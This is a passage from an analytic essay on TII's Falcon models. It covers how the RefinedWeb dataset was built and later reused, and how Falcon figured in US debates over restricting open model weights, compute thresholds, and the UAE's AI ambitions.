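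In May 2025 TII released Falcon-H1 and Falcon Arabic, which it had trained on Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects. TII said that Falcon Arabic matched models up to ten times its size and that Falcon-H1 outperformed similarly sized models from Meta and Alibaba. But according to Bloomberg's report in Gulf News, *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, no Falcon model had ranked in the top 500 on Hugging Face's leaderboard in April, and Falcon had far fewer users than Meta's models.

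The top-500 figure makes Falcon look weaker than it was, because the leaderboard also accepted fine-tuned derivatives and one popular base model could fill dozens of places. But the figure is also a sign that few developers were still building on Falcon. TII had fewer competitors in Arabic, and it already had experience with the language from Noor.

### RefinedWeb and later datasets

Falcon's training data had a longer influence than its weights. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how TII made RefinedWeb from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. TII's software first skipped addresses on a blocklist of adult and spam sites, extracted the main text of each page without its menus and advertisements, and identified the language. It then discarded pages with signs of poor quality, such as heavy repetition or an odd mix of symbols, and cut stray lines such as "sign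 in" prompts.

The software next removed duplicates in two main passes. First, it reduced each page to a short numerical signature, so that it could find near-identical pages without comparing every pair, and removed the extra copies. Then it looked for identical passages of at least 50 tokens in different pages and cut the repeats. Together, filtering and deduplication removed almost 90 percent of the original pages.

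To test the method, TII trained small models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on RefinedWeb and on other public datasets. It also trained models on the raw text and on text that had been filtered but not deduplicated, to see what each stage contributed. Both filtering and deduplication significantly improved the results. Larger models trained on RefinedWeb alone matched the GPT-3 series, which OpenAI had trained on a private curated collection. Many developers had believed that a strong model required hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. In further small-scale experiments, Almazrouei and colleagues found that adding curated text to good web data could make a model worse.

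These tests mostly measured general language ability in English, so they provide little evidence about code or mathematics. TII also supplemented web text with books, online conversations, code and technical writing, which made up 18 percent of Falcon-180B's training mix, according to its model card.

Two large research datasets of 2024 built directly on this work. One was Hugging Face's FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset that took part of its filtering from RefinedWeb and used it as a benchmark to beat. Guilherme Penedo, the RefinedWeb paper's first author, led the project. His team found that deduplicating each of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots separately worked better than deduplicating the whole archive at once.

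The second, DataComp-LM, independently tested RefinedWeb by training the same kind of model on several public datasets. Models trained on RefinedWeb performed better than those trained on C4, RedPajama and Dolma. DataComp-LM then reproduced RefinedWeb's filters as the first stage of its own dataset, but its largest gain came from a step RefinedWeb lacked, a small classifier that kept only the pages most similar to examples of good explanatory writing.

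In December 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb2, which extended the FineWeb approach to more than a thousand languages, with filters and deduplication adjusted for each. Even so, Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

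## Falcon as evidence that AI capability was spreading

Falcon also became evidence in a debate about geography and policy. If a government institute in Abu Dhabi could train a model to rival Meta's, then a few American companies no longer controlled the technology, and the US government would gain little by stopping them from publishing weights. This argument has three premises:

1. Falcon came close to the frontier, the level of the most capable models of its time.
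2. TII built it outside American laboratories.
3. Capable models would keep appearing abroad, so restricting American releases would not contain the capability.

Most of those who cited Falcon used it to support only one of these premises, and some mentioned it only in passing.

### Who cited Falcon

*The Batch* drew the broadest conclusion. In *Falcon Ascends*, it took Falcon-40B's first place in Hugging Face's ranking as a sign that "elite skills are spreading to all parts of the globe". Hugging Face later corrected that ranking.

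In a September 2024 Project Syndicate article, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang used Falcon to explain the rise of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in AI. She wrote that Falcon had matched or beaten models from Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, by several measures. She did not specify a version, but the comparison with Google fits only Falcon-180B, which TII had measured against Google's PaLM-2 Large.

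TIME was more guarded in its 2024 profile of Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council. It described the 2023 Falcon models, as a group, as the best open-source models of their time "by some metrics".

In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, Dahlgren (2024) argued that open-weight models could benefit the US military, which could run them on its own machines and have rival contractors maintain them without depending on the original developer. Falcon-180B appears in the paper only as one row in an appendix of test scores. Dahlgren warned that other countries would not wait for the United States, and gave China as his example.

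American officials paid Falcon little attention. The Senate intelligence committee held a hearing on AI on 19 September 2023, 13 days after TII released Falcon-180B. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for open release because sharing models would help American developers improve them faster than adversaries could build on them. His written statement does not mention Falcon, TII or the UAE. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, warned in his opening statement that published weights helped foreign governments and that American companies had released many of these tools, but he did not name Falcon either (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2024).

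The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined the issue at length for the president in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report drew on 332 public comments and mentions Falcon once, in an endnote quoting the company Stability AI. It omits TII from its examples of developers that publish weights and the UAE from its examples of economies that support open models.

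### How close Falcon came to the frontier

Stability AI, which itself publishes model weights, told NTIA that open models were catching up faster. It said that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but that Llama 2 70B rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months and Falcon-180B surpassed GPT-3.5 after about ten.

The 28-month figure is a poor starting point, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. The ten-month figure depends on the choice of GPT-3.5 as the model to beat. Scores compiled by Dahlgren for MMLU, the multiple-choice test, suggest a longer delay:

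| Model | Release | Country | Weights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | United States | Closed | 69.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | United States | Closed | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | United States | Closed | 86.5 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | UAE | Open | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (instruct) | July 2024 | United States | Open | 87.3 |

Google's PaLM had come within 1.3 points of Falcon-180B's MMLU score 17 months earlier. Llama 3.1, the only open model in Dahlgren's table to beat GPT-4, came out 16 months after it. Developers reported these scores themselves, and they come from a single test, which Dahlgren chose largely because it was old enough to allow comparisons over time.

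Almazrouei and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar figure, estimating that open models trailed closed ones by about 18 months in training compute. They worked for TII, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave NTIA the same figure based on benchmark scores. Another commenter, Unlearn.AI, estimated that open models were six months to a year behind OpenAI, while Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

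Falcon-180B was close to the frontier of 2022. When TII released it, GPT-4 had been available for six months and was well ahead.

Falcon-180B also fell below the compute thresholds that regulators set for the models that worried them most. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶. Falcon-180B reached 38 percent of the European threshold and less than 4 percent of the American one. TII trained the model in 71 days on 4,096 chips. At that pace, it would have needed about six months to reach the European threshold and five years to reach the American one.

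Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Llama 2 70B on several tests. A later model could therefore be much more capable than Falcon-180B and still fall below both thresholds. But NTIA also judged in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find online. Falcon showed that general language ability was spreading, but it is weaker evidence that dangerous abilities were spreading too.

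### What Abu Dhabi supplied

TII was not an American laboratory, but it depended on American technology. It trained Falcon on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. According to *Falcon Ascends*, its design resembled that of OpenAI's GPT-3, with two additions that save memory, FlashAttention and multiquery attention. Researchers in the United States had developed and published all three.

The team was international too. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* was written partly by Guilherme Penedo and other employees of LightOn, the French company that later made Alfred. This part of the project shows Abu Dhabi's ability to buy expertise from abroad at least as much as the growth of expertise at home.

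Abu Dhabi funded and directed Falcon. Al Bannai's council spent millions of dollars on the models, TIME reported, and he decided to publish them. Zhang also emphasised state direction, noting that the UAE had appointed a minister for AI in 2017. But she gave more weight to authoritarian government, which she said let companies train on vast amounts of personal data, and she concluded that democracies could not replicate the UAE's approach.

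Her point about data does not fit the 2023 models. Public web text from RefinedWeb made up 820 billion of Falcon-40B's 1 trillion training tokens, and the rest came from books, code and similar material. When Al Bannai told TIME that private records from hospitals and state-backed industries were "the real jewel", he was talking about future proprietary models. A model of Falcon's quality also did not require an authoritarian state. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, which matched Falcon-180B's score of 70.6 on MMLU.

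Zhang also wrote that the UAE had unrestricted access to advanced chips. By then this was wrong, because the US had required a licence to export such chips there since October 2023. The requirement came too late to affect Falcon-180B, but it gave Washington a way to influence its successors.

Because of this dependence, Falcon is weak evidence that the UAE could have built a competitive model without the United States. It is better evidence that American companies and officials did not decide whether such a model was published, because TII made that decision.

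### Would restricting American releases have worked?

The timing of Falcon's training supports the case against restrictions. TII began training Falcon in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA, so a ban on publishing American weights would not have stopped it, although secrecy about American research methods might have slowed it.

NTIA accepted the general point, writing that "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy" unless other countries able to build such models also restrict them. It added that American restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries.

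Restrictions could still cause delay, but the delay would be much longer for some people than for others. Researchers had removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a mid-sized chat model, for less than $200. Training a model like Falcon-180B from scratch, which took 7 million chip-hours, would cost about $10 million at an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour. Withholding weights therefore mainly delays those who could afford the first sum but not the second, including petty criminals as well as students, academics and small companies. It delays a wealthy government much less, and if that government then publishes its own model, everyone else can use it.

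The delay also shrinks as training becomes cheaper. NTIA cited a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of MosaicML that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $160,000 three years later. A government that restricts weights would gain time, which could be valuable if it used the time to prepare. NTIA recommended that the government track how long open models take to match a closed model's new ability, a period it called the "policymaking runway".

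The third premise also requires that foreign developers be able to match the models Washington would restrict. In July 2024, NTIA judged that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so stopping American releases could have held back a great many users. Falcon does little to change that conclusion. When TII published Falcon-180B, Llama 2 70B had been available for seven weeks and was almost as good, so the Emirati model added little to what people could already download.

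NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks of a class of models clearly outweighed the benefits. It based this view on a broad comparison of risks and benefits in which Falcon played almost no part.

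### One release and lasting capacity

A single strong model does not show that a country can keep up. Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2024, about 85 times as many chips as TII had used for Falcon-180B, and the H100s were newer and faster. EleutherAI told NTIA that money was the main obstacle for open models, and that funding "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". TII's funding came from one government. Its next models were much smaller, and few developers built on them.

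Deals elsewhere in the UAE suggested a longer commitment. Zhang noted that the Emirati company G42 had signed a $100 million deal with the American chip company Cerebras in 2023 to build a supercomputer, and that Microsoft had bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in April 2024. The deals brought in computing power and money, but they also tied Emirati AI more closely to American companies.

Chinese models have since provided far stronger evidence that AI capability is spreading. Dahlgren's table, which runs to July 2024, includes several Chinese open-weight models that outscored Falcon-180B on MMLU. Yi-34B-Chat scored 73.5 with less than a fifth of Falcon's parameters. DeepSeek-V2 scored 78.5, and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B scored 84.2, 2.3 points below GPT-4. Competing companies developed these models and released one version after another, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese.

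Chinese models are a harder test of American control than Falcon, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. TII faced no such restriction when it trained the 2023 Falcon models. Anyone arguing today that American restrictions would fail can cite Chinese models without mentioning Falcon.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to reach similar performance. American openness may therefore have sped up the spread of AI capability that people now cite as a reason not to restrict open models. This weakens the claim that restrictions would have made no difference in 2023, though it does not show that they would work today, since Chinese developers already have the knowledge. The objection applies less to Falcon than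 to the Chinese models, because TII began work before LLaMA existed.

### Falcon as a bid for reputation

Falcon's release can also be understood as an attempt to build the UAE's reputation. TIME reported that Al Bannai decided to give the models away because he thought good results would strengthen the country's credibility and attract talent. In February 2024 he said that, two years earlier, few people would have thought of the UAE as a place for AI.

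TIME judged that the plan had worked. The citations by Zhang and *The Batch* show that Falcon drew attention, but TIME gave no figures for the researchers Abu Dhabi had hoped to attract. It reported that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had made deals with the UAE to use its models. These deals are a more concrete form of influence than a ranking, though they do not mean that the governments will use the models widely.

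Al Bannai presented Falcon as an alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players", which would obviously appeal to a government wary of depending on an American company. American advocates of openness hoped for similar influence. LeCun wanted the world to build on models developed in the United States that reflected its values. NTIA thought that wide use of American open models would help the United States set global norms, and that developing countries with access to them might rely less on models from rival states.

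Even if Falcon was built for prestige, it could still be evidence that AI skills were spreading, because the motive does not make the model less capable. The motive is a reason to discount TII's more generous comparisons, such as placing Falcon-180B "just behind" GPT-4. It also affects how long the releases were likely to continue, since a company that publishes weights to win customers needs those customers to return, whereas a government may get most of the prestige from its first success.

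A government can also trade openness for something it wants more. Abu Dhabi needed American chips, and Washington could have made their supply conditional on limits on what TII published. Even without American pressure, Al Bannai did not plan to publish everything that Abu Dhabi built. He told TIME that he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but he also expected the UAE to use private data to train proprietary models for governments and businesses.
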